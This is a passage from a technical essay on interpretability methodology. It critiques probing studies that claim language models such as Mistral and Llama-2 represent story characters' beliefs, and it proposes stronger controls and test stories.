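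Another baseline is a copy of the model with random weights, which Li and colleagues used for Othello-GPT. If a linear probe reached 65% on a random copy of Mistral and 78% on the real one, only the 13-point difference would have to come from what Mistral learned. The comparison matters most for powerful probes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model. Bortoletto and colleagues did not include a random copy among their twelve models.

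The simplest baseline trains a linear classifier on word counts from the story and the statement, without using the language model. On pairs like Noor's, it should score about 50%, because it can't combine the ending with the statement. A clearly higher score would mean that the dataset's wording alone predicts the answer.

### Permuted labels in the belief experiments

Bortoletto and colleagues criticise Zhu and colleagues for leaving possible confounds uncontrolled. Their own worry was that larger models might get higher scores simply because the probes on them have more weights. (They put the largest number at 16,385, though a single probe of the kind described earlier needs only 8,193 for Llama-2-70B's 8,192 components.)

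To check whether the probes had learned the task themselves, the researchers randomly shuffled the protagonist labels across the dataset, then trained and tested probes on the shuffled labels. These probes consistently scored at chance, while probes trained on the real labels scored well above chance in the Llama-2 models. Pythia's scores on the real labels were too low for a useful comparison. The researchers conclude that "high-dimensional probes cannot learn random label mappings" and that their belief probes don't rely on spurious correlations.

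They say their control follows Hewitt and Liang, but it leaves out the feature that makes a control task informative. Hewitt and Liang's random labels stay the same for each word, so memorising them helps on the test. With permuted labels, the label of a held-out pair is unrelated to anything in training, so any classifier will be right about half the time, whether it is a lookup table or a neural network with a billion weights that has memorised every training pair.

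With the control score fixed at chance, selectivity becomes

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy} - 50\%$$

Selectivity adds no information beyond the accuracy here, because no probe, large or small, can predict random labels for held-out pairs better than chance. Llama-2-13B has a selectivity of about 30 points and Pythia-12B about 10 only because their accuracies were 80% and 60%. The claim that large probes can't learn random labels is also wrong if it is about training. By Cover's result, a probe with 4,097 parameters can fit any labels for 600 pairs in general position.

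This simplified control seems to be common. Barez and colleagues' survey also describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", without requiring that the labels recur. In an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto and colleagues said they were studying "memorisation issues within the probes". The later version makes the broader claim about spurious correlations, but permuted labels can't support it, because permuting breaks the link between the label and every feature of the story, spurious or not.

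The control rules out some simpler errors. The permuted scores would have been far above 50% if the researchers had accidentally tested their probes on the training examples, or if picking the best of many layers could produce a high score by luck. The control would not reveal near-identical stories in the training and test sets, because each copy would get its own random label.

The permuted scores also help explain why the protagonist probes scored below chance in the early layers. The permuted probes had the same activations and could overfit just as easily, but they stayed at chance. This supports the explanation that the below-chance accuracy came from having pairs from the same story in both the training and test sets, since permuting destroys the relation between those pairs' labels.

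With such a split, even a probe that has access to the two separate facts, but not to their combination, can do worse than chance. Suppose three of Noor's pairs are in the training set, and let *T* be the weighted sum that the probe computes. Because each fact adds its own amount to *T*, the other three pairs determine the total for the fourth:

$$T(\text{unseen, oat}) = T(\text{seen, oat}) + T(\text{unseen, almond}) - T(\text{seen, almond})$$

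If the probe has fitted the three training pairs, the first two totals on the right are negative and the third is positive, so the result is negative. The probe therefore outputs "false", but Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk. Whichever pair is left out, a probe that has fitted the other three always gets it wrong.

The appendix gives the training algorithm, the penalty and the random seed, but not the number of training pairs or whether the four pairs from each story stayed together. The paper's code link is a placeholder.

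### Fewer components and models of equal width

Bortoletto and colleagues' other control is more informative. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, without using the labels. They then trained probes on only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 of these directions, and a reduced set was generally enough to recover most of the original accuracy.

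A probe on 100 components can fit fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of the labellings of 600 pairs, so it can hardly memorise the labels. If it still does well on held-out pairs, the full probe's score doesn't depend on having thousands of weights. The setting with 1,000 components shows little about this, because 800 pairs can vary in at most 799 independent directions.

The result also shows that the probe can read the label from directions in which the activations vary a lot. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that belief representations lie in a low-dimensional part of the activation space, which is reasonable if "belief representations" means whatever the probe reads. But the main directions of variation could also reflect the wording of the ending or the form of the statement, so reducing the number of components doesn't show what the probe reads.

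Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from comparisons that the researchers made for another purpose. Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B both have 5,120 components per activation, so probes on them have the same number of weights. The stories and labels were also the same, but accuracy was about 20 points higher for Llama-2. The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B both have 4,096 components, and the probes scored much higher on the chat version. The size of the probe can't explain either difference, so something about the activations must. But one model's activations might make it easier for a probe to fit the labels, as in ELMo's two layers.

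### A control task for beliefs

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks need something that recurs in the training and test data and that a probe could memorize, such as the word in part-of-speech tagging. In belief stories, it could be the objects. Suppose that in a dozen stories someone swaps oat milk for almond milk. A probe could then learn, as a rule about milk only, that "the statement names oat milk and the character didn't see the swap" goes with "true". It would do well on other stories about milk without learning anything that applies to keys or umbrellas.

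The following experiment would test for this:

1. Researchers write stories about 20 pairs of objects, with 12 stories for each pair and different characters and settings in each. Every story has two endings and two statements, as in BigToM.
2. For each pair of objects, they use nine stories for training and three for testing, and keep all versions of a story together. They also write test stories about several pairs of objects that never appear in training.
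3. They train a probe on the real protagonist labels.
4. For the control task, they choose ten of the 20 pairs of objects at random and reverse the protagonist label in all the stories about them, in training and testing alike. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels.

If milk is among the reversed pairs, the control label for the "oat milk" statement is "false" whenever Noor would believe that statement. The reversal preserves the structure of the task, since each story still has two true and two false labels that depend on both the ending and the statement. A probe that memorised the answers for each pair of objects would do as well on the control task as on the real one. A probe that read the same belief signal in all the stories would be right about ten pairs and wrong about the other ten, scoring 50%. Exactly half the pairs have to be reversed to get this score. If independent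 coin tosses happened to reverse only eight, that probe would score 60%.

| Real labels, familiar objects | Control labels | Real labels, new objects | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About 50% | High | The probe reads something that stories about different objects share |
| High | High | About 50% | The probe has memorised answers for particular objects |
| High | High | High | The probe can memorise such answers but doesn't need to |
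| About 50% | About 50% | About 50% | The label is not linearly decodable here |

The second premise requires a high score on new objects. The control score shows how much evidence a high score on familiar objects provides, which matters when researchers have no new objects to test. The researchers should repeat the control with different random choices of the ten pairs, because a single choice might be easy or hard by chance.

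BigToM probably gives a probe less opportunity for this kind of memorising than part-of-speech tagging does, because its templates describe many different situations. The control matters more for ToMi, whose short stories reuse the same names, objects and containers. However, BigToM repeats wording such as "sees" and "does not see" in its endings. A probe that relied on that wording would pass this control, because the wording is the same for all objects.

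### The best of 1,024 heads

Even small probes can score well by chance if enough of them are trained. Zhu and colleagues trained protagonist probes on 1,024 heads and highlighted the best. Suppose that none of the heads contained useful information and that each probe's accuracy was measured on 80 test pairs. The scores would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, and the best of 1,024 independent probes would be expected to score about 68%.

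A test set of 80 pairs is plausible. The best head's average score over 100 random divisions of the data has a 95% confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2%. The width of that interval implies that the score varied by about 4.6 points from one division to the next, which is roughly what a test set of 80 pairs would produce. If each test set was a fifth of the data, there were about 400 pairs in total.

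Averaging over the divisions uses all 400 pairs and lowers the highest accuracy expected by chance among uninformative heads to about 58%. The best head reaches 78.3%, more than eleven standard deviations above chance, so the number of heads tested has no practical effect on the conclusion that some of them allow better-than-chance decoding.

The number of heads tested matters for the more specific claim that the ten best heads exceed 75%, because Zhu and colleagues corrected for only ten tests. Correcting for all 1,024 heads would lower the significance threshold from 0.005 to about 0.00005.

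A stricter threshold wouldn't correct for all 100 divisions reusing the same stories. If we treat the pairs as independent, the uncertainty from this source is about four points either way. The best head's true accuracy could then be from about 74% to 82%, which is not clearly above 75% even before correcting for having picked the best head.

Selecting the best layer could also exaggerate the effect of model size in Bortoletto and colleagues' study, which characterised each model by its best layer. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, while Pythia-70M has 6. If the layers were independent and probe scores had a standard deviation of four points, the best of 80 useless probes would be expected to score about 60%, and the best of 6 about 55%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the advantage from having more layers to choose from is probably smaller. This advantage also can't explain the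 gap between Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B, which have 40 and 36 layers.

Permuted labels suit this problem well. For each story, researchers would toss a coin to decide whether to reverse all four of its labels or leave them alone. They would then retrain all the probes, record the best one's score, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the best real probe beats at least 950 of these scores, luck in choosing among the heads is unlikely to explain its result. For Mistral, this means training about a million probes with 129 adjustable numbers each, which takes little computing once the activations are stored.

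The procedure tests whether any head is better than chance, but doesn't correct the best head's accuracy for selection bias. For an unbiased estimate, researchers would have to choose the head on one set of stories and measure its accuracy on a separate set.

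## Whether the probe reads belief or something that goes with it

Even if a probe hasn't memorised its examples and didn't score well by chance as the best of a thousand, it can still read the wrong thing. The argument's third premise requires that the probe read Noor's belief, not another property that matches it in every test story. How many such properties there could be depends on how the labels are built.

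In the earlier example, the protagonist label was the product of two facts: *s*, whether Noor sees the swap, and *a*, which milk the statement names. To cover other stories, we can replace *a* with *n*, which is +1 if the statement names the new state of affairs and −1 if it names the old one. The oracle label is then *n*, and the protagonist label is *sn*, which records whether *s* and *n* agree. This description doesn't mention belief. The product of any two features of the text that have the same values as *s* and *n* will equal the protagonist label in every row.

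A linear probe can't multiply features, so it can predict the protagonist label correctly only if the activations contain an additional feature. It doesn't need one to predict the four-way label, which records both labels at once.

### Telling four corners apart

Each row of Noor's table is a corner of a square with *s* on one axis and *n* on the other. The four-way probe picks the row with the highest weighted sum. Suppose that it gives the row with the values *s*ᵣ and *n*ᵣ the score

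$$\text{score}_r = k\,(s_r s + n_r n)$$

where *k* is a positive number. An activation at one of the corners then scores 2*k* for its own row, 0 for the two neighbouring rows and −2*k* for the opposite row. Its own row always wins. The probability that the probe assigns to it is

$$p = \frac{e^{2k}}{e^{2k} + 2 + e^{-2k}} = \frac{1}{(1+e^{-2k})^2}$$

which is 96% for *k* = 2 and approaches 100% as *k* grows. The right row also determines whether Noor believes the statement, so the four-way probe arrives at the protagonist label although none of its four sums contains the product. It does so by picking the highest sum, and that step is not linear.

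The figures in Zhu and colleagues' appendix suggest that this happens in Mistral. The ten best heads for the four-way label are in layers 12 to 16 and score between 77.9% and 79.0%. A probe that picks the right row is also right about Noor, so these probes get the protagonist label right at least that often. But none of these heads is among the ten best for the protagonist label alone, which are all in layer 10 and score at least 76.5%. A probe trained only on the protagonist label must therefore have done worse on that label than the four-way probe did on the same heads. The difference may be only a point or two, which is within the margin of error for some heads, but it could be much larger because most of Mistral's heads are at chance on the protagonist label. The two facts seem easier to read from these heads than their combination.

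The case for belief therefore rests on the two-way probes.

### Combinations with no obvious use

Some heads in layer 10 contain something that can be used in place of *sn*. To conclude that Mistral produced it while working out what Noor believes, we have to assume that models don't produce such combinations for no reason.

Samuel Marks, who had studied how language models distinguish true statements from false ones, used to assume this. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind claimed that if linear probes can read two features from a model, a linear probe can usually also read their exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. Marks found this so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it, but they showed that Shah was right. Marks reported the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). Two features agree exactly when their exclusive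 or is false, so flipping the signs of a probe's weights and bias turns a probe for exclusive or into a probe for agreement.

Marks took true and false statements about which country a city is in, some of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's residual stream in layer 14, at the full stop. One probe had to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. A model has no obvious use for this combination, yet the probe was nearly perfect on held-out statements. Probes did as well on every other pair of features Marks tried, including whether a passage of random text ended in "true" or "false" and in "banana" or "shed".

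Bortoletto and colleagues also studied Llama-2-13B, and their protagonist probes on it reached about 80%, so a pointless combination of features was easier to read from this model than a character's belief. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Marks's features are single words in short sentences, while Noor's story takes several sentences to establish what she saw. Still, being able to read a combination from a model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

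Marks and his readers discussed several explanations, and more than one could be right.

- **Interference.** One reader suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because some attention heads help to carry both. Suppose that the model writes *n* along a direction *u*, but with a small disturbance along *v* that depends on *s*. The result is *n*(*u* + ε*sv*) = *nu* + ε*snv*, which contains the product *sn* with the small strength ε. A probe can make up for the weak signal with a large weight.
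- **Computing in advance.** Early layers can't know which combinations later layers will need, so a model may learn to produce many and ignore most of them. Combinations with "not" would be especially useful, since "not" reverses what a statement says.
- **Other useful features.** A model may compute many features that each correlate a little with the combination, and a probe can add up these weak signals.

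Chance alone doesn't seem to make an exclusive or readable. When Marks shuffled Llama's weights, probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but they read the exclusive or of the two with no better than the 75% accuracy a probe can get by detecting whether at least one is present. However, random layers made exclusive-ors readable in one reader's simulation, provided that the input contained the features more than once.

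The finding doesn't always hold, either. A reader who tried to replicate it on another model, with product reviews in place of cities, got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their exclusive or. Readers who looked at Pythia-70M found that accuracy on the exclusive or exceeded 75% only in the last layer, and only at one stage of training.

A model also can't make every combination of its features linearly readable if combinations can involve any number of features. One reader used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that making all the exclusive-ors of *m* features linearly readable takes about 2^(*m*/2) components. Llama-2-13B's residual stream has 5,120 components, which rules this out for 25 features or more. But the limit doesn't prevent combinations of only two features from being readable, and the protagonist label needs only two.

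In an exchange under the post, Marks gave "true according to Alice" as an example of an odd feature that a probe might pick up by mistake. The reply was that this feature isn't odd, because keeping track of what Alice believes helps a model predict text. The same holds for the protagonist label, which amounts to "true according to Noor". This makes it more plausible that a model computes her belief to help predict text, but the argument rests on what would be useful to the model, and the probe's accuracy doesn't strengthen it.

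A better baseline could test whether the protagonist label is easier to decode than a similar label that doesn't track belief about the milk. Researchers would add an irrelevant sentence to each story, in which a customer sees or doesn't see that it has started to rain, and train a probe to detect whether this sentence agrees with *n*. The new label has the same structure as the protagonist label and uses much the same words, but it corresponds to nobody's belief about milk. If a probe decodes it just as well, the protagonist probe's score is no evidence that the model tracks belief. If the protagonist label is much easier to decode, the model links what Noor saw to what the statement says.

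### Mixed selectivity and held-out conditions

Neuroscientists had met the same difficulty in the brain. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of a task's variables, such as a certain picture at a certain point in a sequence. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues showed in monkeys that this lets linear classifiers sort a task's conditions in a great many ways, including some that mean nothing in the task. The number of possible sortings fell when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that mixed responses are useful even if most of the individual combinations aren't.

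If a classifier can read almost any grouping, its success on one of them is weak evidence. Bernardi and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, cross-condition generalisation, in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020). Ordinary decoding trains and tests a classifier on examples from the same conditions, whereas cross-condition generalisation tests it on conditions that were absent from training. For example, a classifier might learn to distinguish two contexts while a monkey looks at some pictures and then have to distinguish them with other pictures. It will tend to fail if it relies on responses to particular combinations of context and picture, but will succeed if it reads a context signal that is the same in all conditions.

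Applying this test to Noor takes some care. It may seem natural to train the probe on the stories in which she sees the swap and test it on the others. But when she sees the swap, the protagonist and oracle labels are the same, so the probe can't learn which of them it is supposed to predict. Suppose that *n* has strength α in the activations and the product *sn* has strength β, along separate directions. On the training stories both signals match the label, and the probe will normally weight each in proportion to its strength. On the other stories they point in opposite directions, and the probe's total is

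$$T = y\,(\beta^2 - \alpha^2)$$

where *y* is +1 if Noor believes the statement and −1 if she doesn't. The probe gets every test example right if β is larger than α, and every one wrong if it is smaller. Since the oracle label is far easier to decode than the protagonist label, it would probably fail, even on a model that tracks belief perfectly well. Training on one statement and testing on the other has the same defect, with *s* in place of *n*.

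The held-out condition should therefore be one that doesn't affect the labels, such as how Noor finds out about the swap. One could train a probe on all four rows of stories in which she sees or misses the swap, then test it on all four rows of stories in which someone tells her about it or doesn't. Marks ran a comparable check on his city statements. A truth probe he trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. The second result shows that even an accurate probe may depend on a feature that never varied in its training data.

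### How a tiny model gets the facts right

The other ingredient of the protagonist label, *n*, may also be simpler than it seems. When Bortoletto and colleagues asked Pythia-70M, the smallest of their models, what the characters in BigToM believe, it chose the right one of two answers only 41% of the time, whether or not the character had seen the change. Yet an oracle probe on its activations reached 95%.

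This model would have to be surprisingly good at following stories to work out what was in Noor's pitcher. But the oracle label only requires telling the new state from the old one, and the wording often makes that easy. Before the statement, Noor's story mentions oat milk three times and almond milk once, so a model could identify the new state as the milk mentioned less often. The new state also comes last in the story.

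In many cases, a reader may be able to guess whether a statement is true in the story without even reading the story. Zhu and colleagues print examples of stories in which steering corrected Mistral's answer. In eight of the first nine, the new state involves damage, absence or danger: a branch with no ripe mangoes, damaged coral, crushed tomatoes, a projector without power, an empty oyster, a sea without fish, a dangerously hot kiln and wilted flowers. The ninth has flour where there should be sugar. These nine aren't a random sample, but the pattern is what one would expect from a template in which an event upsets a character's plans. A reader who saw only "The vase contains wilted flowers" could guess that it was true in the story.

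Giving the model the statement without the story would show how much this matters. If the oracle probe still scored well above 50%, part of its accuracy on full stories would come from whether a statement sounds like bad news. Zhu and colleagues call the oracle label the model's own belief, which would then be misleading for a second reason. The probe for "what the model believes" might partly be reading whether the statement sounds like bad news, and the probe for "what Noor believes" might partly be reading that combined with how the story ends.

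Because the ingredients are easy to compute, a model could have the combination without understanding either what happened to the milk or what Noor thinks about it. Easy ingredients don't make the combination itself any easier to compute, though, and Pythia-12B, a much larger relative of Pythia-70M, reached only about 60% on the protagonist label.

### Scores below chance

Bortoletto and colleagues blame overfitting for the early-layer protagonist probes that scored below 50%. They suggest that these probes pick up accidental features because early layers mix the representations of individual words. But if pairs from the same story ended up in both the training and test sets, the balance of labels within each story would also push scores below chance. If a random four fifths of all pairs went into training, the other three pairs from a test pair's story would all be in the training set about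 half the time, and the more common label among them would always be the wrong one for the test pair. A probe that learned only the more common label in each story's training pairs, and guessed when there was a tie, would be right only about 16% of the time overall.

Marks also found that some of his probes on the shuffled Llama scored below 50%, and a reader asked how that was possible. He realised that his random split of a small, balanced dataset had made the test examples depend on the training examples. If the statements about India in the training set were mostly true, those left for the test had to be mostly false. He checked this by repeating the experiments with 10,000 inputs. One could test the same explanation in the belief experiments by keeping all four pairs of a story on the same side of the split. If the label structure is the cause, early-layer scores should return to 50%,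 however badly the probe overfits.

The two explanations are compatible. A probe has to overfit before the balance of the labels can lower its accuracy, so it makes sense that Bortoletto and colleagues saw their probes return to chance when they trained them for fewer than ten steps. They also describe the accuracy curves as U-shaped, which would fit a model that first gathers enough information for a probe to identify the story and only later combines *s* and *n*.

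If so, the low scores are informative. At a layer scoring 30%, the probe would be able to recognise the story but not yet read the combination, which would become readable roughly at the layer where the curve rises above 50%. Zhu and colleagues' code sets low scores to 50%, which makes such a layer look as if it held no information. A curve that falls and then rises is good evidence that the model, rather than the probe, combines the facts, but it isn't evidence about whether the combination is a belief.

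### Stories in which the readings disagree

Instead of belief, the probe could be reading the wording that the rule described earlier uses. That rule picks the first milk named if the ending contains "not" and the last one otherwise. In all nine examples just described, the character "does not" see, notice or feel something. The last-mentioned state is the same in both versions of a story, so it can't account for the protagonist label by itself, but it can when combined with whether the ending contains "not".

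A more serious alternative is that the probe reads a record of what the character perceived. The model might keep track of the last thing Noor saw in the pitcher and compare the statement with that. This would be a real achievement, because the model would be distinguishing what Noor witnessed from what happened. But people also form beliefs from what others tell them and from their own reasoning, and a record of what they saw would leave out those beliefs.

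Another possibility is that the probe reads whether a sentence fits the story. In the example that Zhu and colleagues show, the statement is "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", but in the prompts that Bortoletto and colleagues print, it begins with "Noor believes". With that wording, the protagonist label matches whether the printed sentence is true. The model would still have to work out Noor's belief to judge this sentence correctly, but the direction that the probe found would track whether sentences in general are true. It should then also separate true from false sentences that have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs, such as "The coffee shop is busy".

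To find which words influence their probes' readings, Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral on the stories and projected the activations of its best heads onto the directions of the four-way probes. They then computed gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input word would change the projection. The most influential words described the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether she perceived that event. The researchers think this focus on the causes of belief helps explain why the directions generalise.

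A model that tracked beliefs would have to attend to the event and to whether Noor saw it, but so would a model that followed the rule about wording, because those passages contain the "not" and the names of the two milks. It is also odd that the character's desire should matter if the probe reads belief, since Noor's wish to make a cappuccino doesn't affect what she thinks is in the pitcher. Gradients can show which words matter, but not how the model combines them. The four-way directions also don't need the combined feature.

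Stories in which the alternatives give different answers would be more informative. In the original stories they all coincide with Noor's belief. Three variations would separate them:

- **Being told.** A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor does not see the swap, but the coworker tells her about it.
- **A transparent container.** The pitcher is made of glass, and the coworker replaces the oat milk with chocolate milk. Noor does not see the swap, but she looks at the pitcher before she uses it.
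- **A mistaken inference.** The baristas always leave the carton next to a pitcher they have just refilled. Nobody touches Noor's oat milk, but a customer puts down an almond-milk carton beside it. Noor does not see the customer do this, but she sees the carton.

The readings then give these answers:

| Story | Wording rule | Milk Noor last saw in the pitcher | Milk in the pitcher | Noor's belief |
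|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sees the swap | Almond | Almond | Almond | Almond |
| Original, misses the swap | Oat | Oat | Almond | Oat |
| Being told | Oat | Oat | Almond | Almond |
| Transparent container | Oat | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Mistaken inference | Oat | Oat | Oat | Almond |

The transparent container case separates the wording rule from the other readings, but it can't distinguish a belief from a record of what Noor saw. The case in which Noor is told can distinguish them, but a probe that had switched to reading the facts would also give the right answer there. The mistaken inference is the only case in which Noor's belief differs from everything else in the table. Versions in which the coworker lies to her would be even better, since a false belief from testimony is hard to get right with any shortcut designed for perception.

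Researchers would train a probe on the original stories and apply it to the new ones without retraining, because a retrained probe could find a new cue. They would also have to ask the model about each story. If the model answers that Noor expects oat milk after the coworker has told her otherwise, a probe that outputs "oat" may be reading the model's state correctly. The most telling cases are those in which the model answers correctly and the probe doesn't, because the model then works out Noor's belief without relying on what the probe reads.

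A single success wouldn't show that the probe reads belief, since the model could have a separate shortcut for cases where a character is told something. But on that explanation, every new way of forming a belief requires another shortcut, and one probe would have to read all of them along the same direction. With enough such cases, it eventually becomes simpler to suppose that the direction represents what they have in common.

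### Transfer to other stories and tasks

The existing experiments include a partial version of this test, and it is the best reply to the rival readings. Zhu and colleagues used several kinds of story. In their ToMi example, Evelyn leaves the cellar before Owen moves the belt, and the story never mentions seeing or noticing and doesn't contain the word "not". The backward-belief task replaces the sentence about what Noor saw with one about what she does, in which she either uses the milk in the pitcher or goes back to the fridge for oat milk. A model could not rely on "does not see" in either case. Yet probes could decode the protagonist label from some heads on all of these materials, and largely the same heads did well throughout.

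This makes it unlikely that everything depends on one phrase. But the evidence for a shared belief representation is weaker, because the comparisons use the four-way probes. A head that contains neither *s* nor *n* gets 25% on the four-way label, and a head that contains only *n* gets 50%, because it can narrow the four rows to two. If the same heads carry *n* on BigToM and on ToMi, their four-way scores will correlate across the two benchmarks even if none of them encodes anything about belief. The reported correlation of 0.86 combines this effect with any information about the characters that the same heads carry on both benchmarks.

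The similarity between the probes' directions has the same weakness. For the row in which Noor believes something false, the four-way direction is roughly −*s* − *n*. Suppose that two tasks encode *n* in the same way but encode what the character knows in completely unrelated ways. If both parts have equal weight, the cosine similarity of the two directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) is

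$$\frac{1}{1+1} = 0.5$$

and it rises to 4/(4+1) = 0.8 if *n* has twice the weight of *s*. Directions that look very similar may therefore share only the part about the statement. The oracle label is much easier to read than the protagonist label, so a heavy weight on *n* is quite plausible.

Zhu and colleagues also improved Mistral's answers on ToMi by steering it with directions from BigToM. This is a stronger kind of transfer, but it again uses the four-way directions. Comparisons using the two-way protagonist probes would be more useful for the third premise. Researchers could check whether the heads' accuracies on the protagonist label alone correlate across tasks, and whether a protagonist probe trained on Noor's stories still works on Evelyn's.

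Even perfect transfer from Noor to Evelyn would leave one other explanation, that the probe reads what each character perceived rather than what she believes. Noor and Evelyn each know only what they witnessed, so either explanation would fit both. To rule this one out, a probe trained on cases where characters see what happens would have to keep working when someone tells them what happened or when they draw the wrong conclusion from a carton.

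## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe reads what Noor believes about the milk, the model may not use that information. The argument's fourth premise requires the model to use it, for example to predict what she will say or do. Two studies from 2020 found that networks contain information that a probe can read but makes no difference to their task.

### Verb tense that a network doesn't need

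Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that learn to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Probes can read the tense of a sentence's main verb from such networks, and researchers had taken results of this kind to show what the networks rely on. To test that inference, Ravichander and colleagues filtered a large collection of sentence pairs, keeping only those with both main verbs in the past tense, which left about 70,000 for training. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose between the three answers.

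They trained some networks on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of the whole collection, then probed all of them for tense, where guessing would be right half the time. In the simplest network, which just adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, the probe was right 82.2% of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.4% when it hadn't. The results for whether the subject or object was singular or plural were similar. The probes couldn't have done this by memorising verbs, because their training and test sentences used different verbs. The past-tense collection probably included some sentences in other tenses, since the automatic sorting agreed with the probing benchmark's tense labels only about 89% of the time, but a few such sentences are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

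Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors in the simplest network, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. A chat model also retains much of what it learned in earlier training. Tracking beliefs probably helped it predict some of its training text, but that doesn't mean it uses the same information to answer a multiple-choice question about Noor.

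### Removing grammar from BERT

Harding's test for use is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on BERT's last layer and removed the directions it used from all the activations. Then they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction *ŵ* of length one, removal means

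$$x' = x - (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,\hat{w}$$

Removing many directions damages a network whatever information they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, which is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct afterwards | Words correct after random removal |
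|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet BERT predicted words at least as well after this information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information harmed its predictions far more than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT's activations have only 768 components, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm as removing grammatical relations.

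Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT relied on it, though six properties are too few to conclude much. The phrase result also holds only for the last layer. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and then carry them along without using them. When they hid the words, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, from 57.7%. Whether a network uses a property can therefore depend on the layer and the task, so a claim that a model uses a character's belief should specify both.

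### Wrong letters and right beliefs

Mistral could be another network that contains information it doesn't use. It answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly, while its best protagonist probe was right on 76% of false-belief examples. If the two sets of stories are comparable, the probe was right and the answer wrong in at least 43% of cases.

But the multiple-choice format was part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues print wrong answers that steering later corrected, and in three of the first nine, Mistral chose the wrong letter but wrote the right belief. In one story, a cook doesn't notice that a cat has crushed his tomatoes. Mistral chose the option in which he believes they are crushed, but wrote next to the letter that he believes they are ripe and perfect, although they are actually crushed. Mistral could evidently state the cook's belief, but that belief didn't determine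 which letter it chose.

### Steering Mistral

To find out whether the directions from their probes affect Mistral's answers, Zhu and colleagues added them to its activations as it wrote. If *z* is the activation of head *h* in layer *l*, the residual stream *x* after the heads have contributed is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\left(z_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

Without the last term, this is what the attention heads normally do, with the matrix *Q* converting each head's activation into a contribution to the stream. The direction θ comes from the probe, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. Zhu and colleagues steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and left the others alone. These are the results on forward belief, where the model has to infer a belief from what the character saw:

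| Steering | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true according to the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in the story" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The joint direction comes from the four-way probe and points towards examples in which the character believes something false. Steering Mistral along it doubled the model's accuracy on false-belief questions, while steering along random directions had almost no effect. The model's general abilities stayed intact. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral scored 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the direction has a "pivotal role" in the model's reasoning about other minds.

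### The direction that did nothing

The argument is about the direction from the protagonist probe, and steering along that direction changed almost nothing. It had no clear effect in DeepSeek either, where accuracy on false-belief questions was 47% without steering, 50% with the protagonist direction and 49% with a random one.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's signal for what is true in the story may have outweighed the push. Steering away from that signal raised false-belief accuracy to 49%, which fits their explanation. A simpler possibility is that later layers don't use the protagonist direction. If so, the fourth premise is false for what the probe decodes.

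The failure isn't conclusive, though, because the protagonist label marks whether the single statement the model has just read is true according to Noor, whereas a multiple-choice question offers both milks. Steering that makes both answers seem a little more "true according to Noor" favours neither, so it might have no effect even in a model that uses this information to judge single statements. Steering along the oracle direction could still change the model's answer if the oracle probe was partly reading whether a statement describes the old or the new state of affairs, since only one of the two answers describes the old state.

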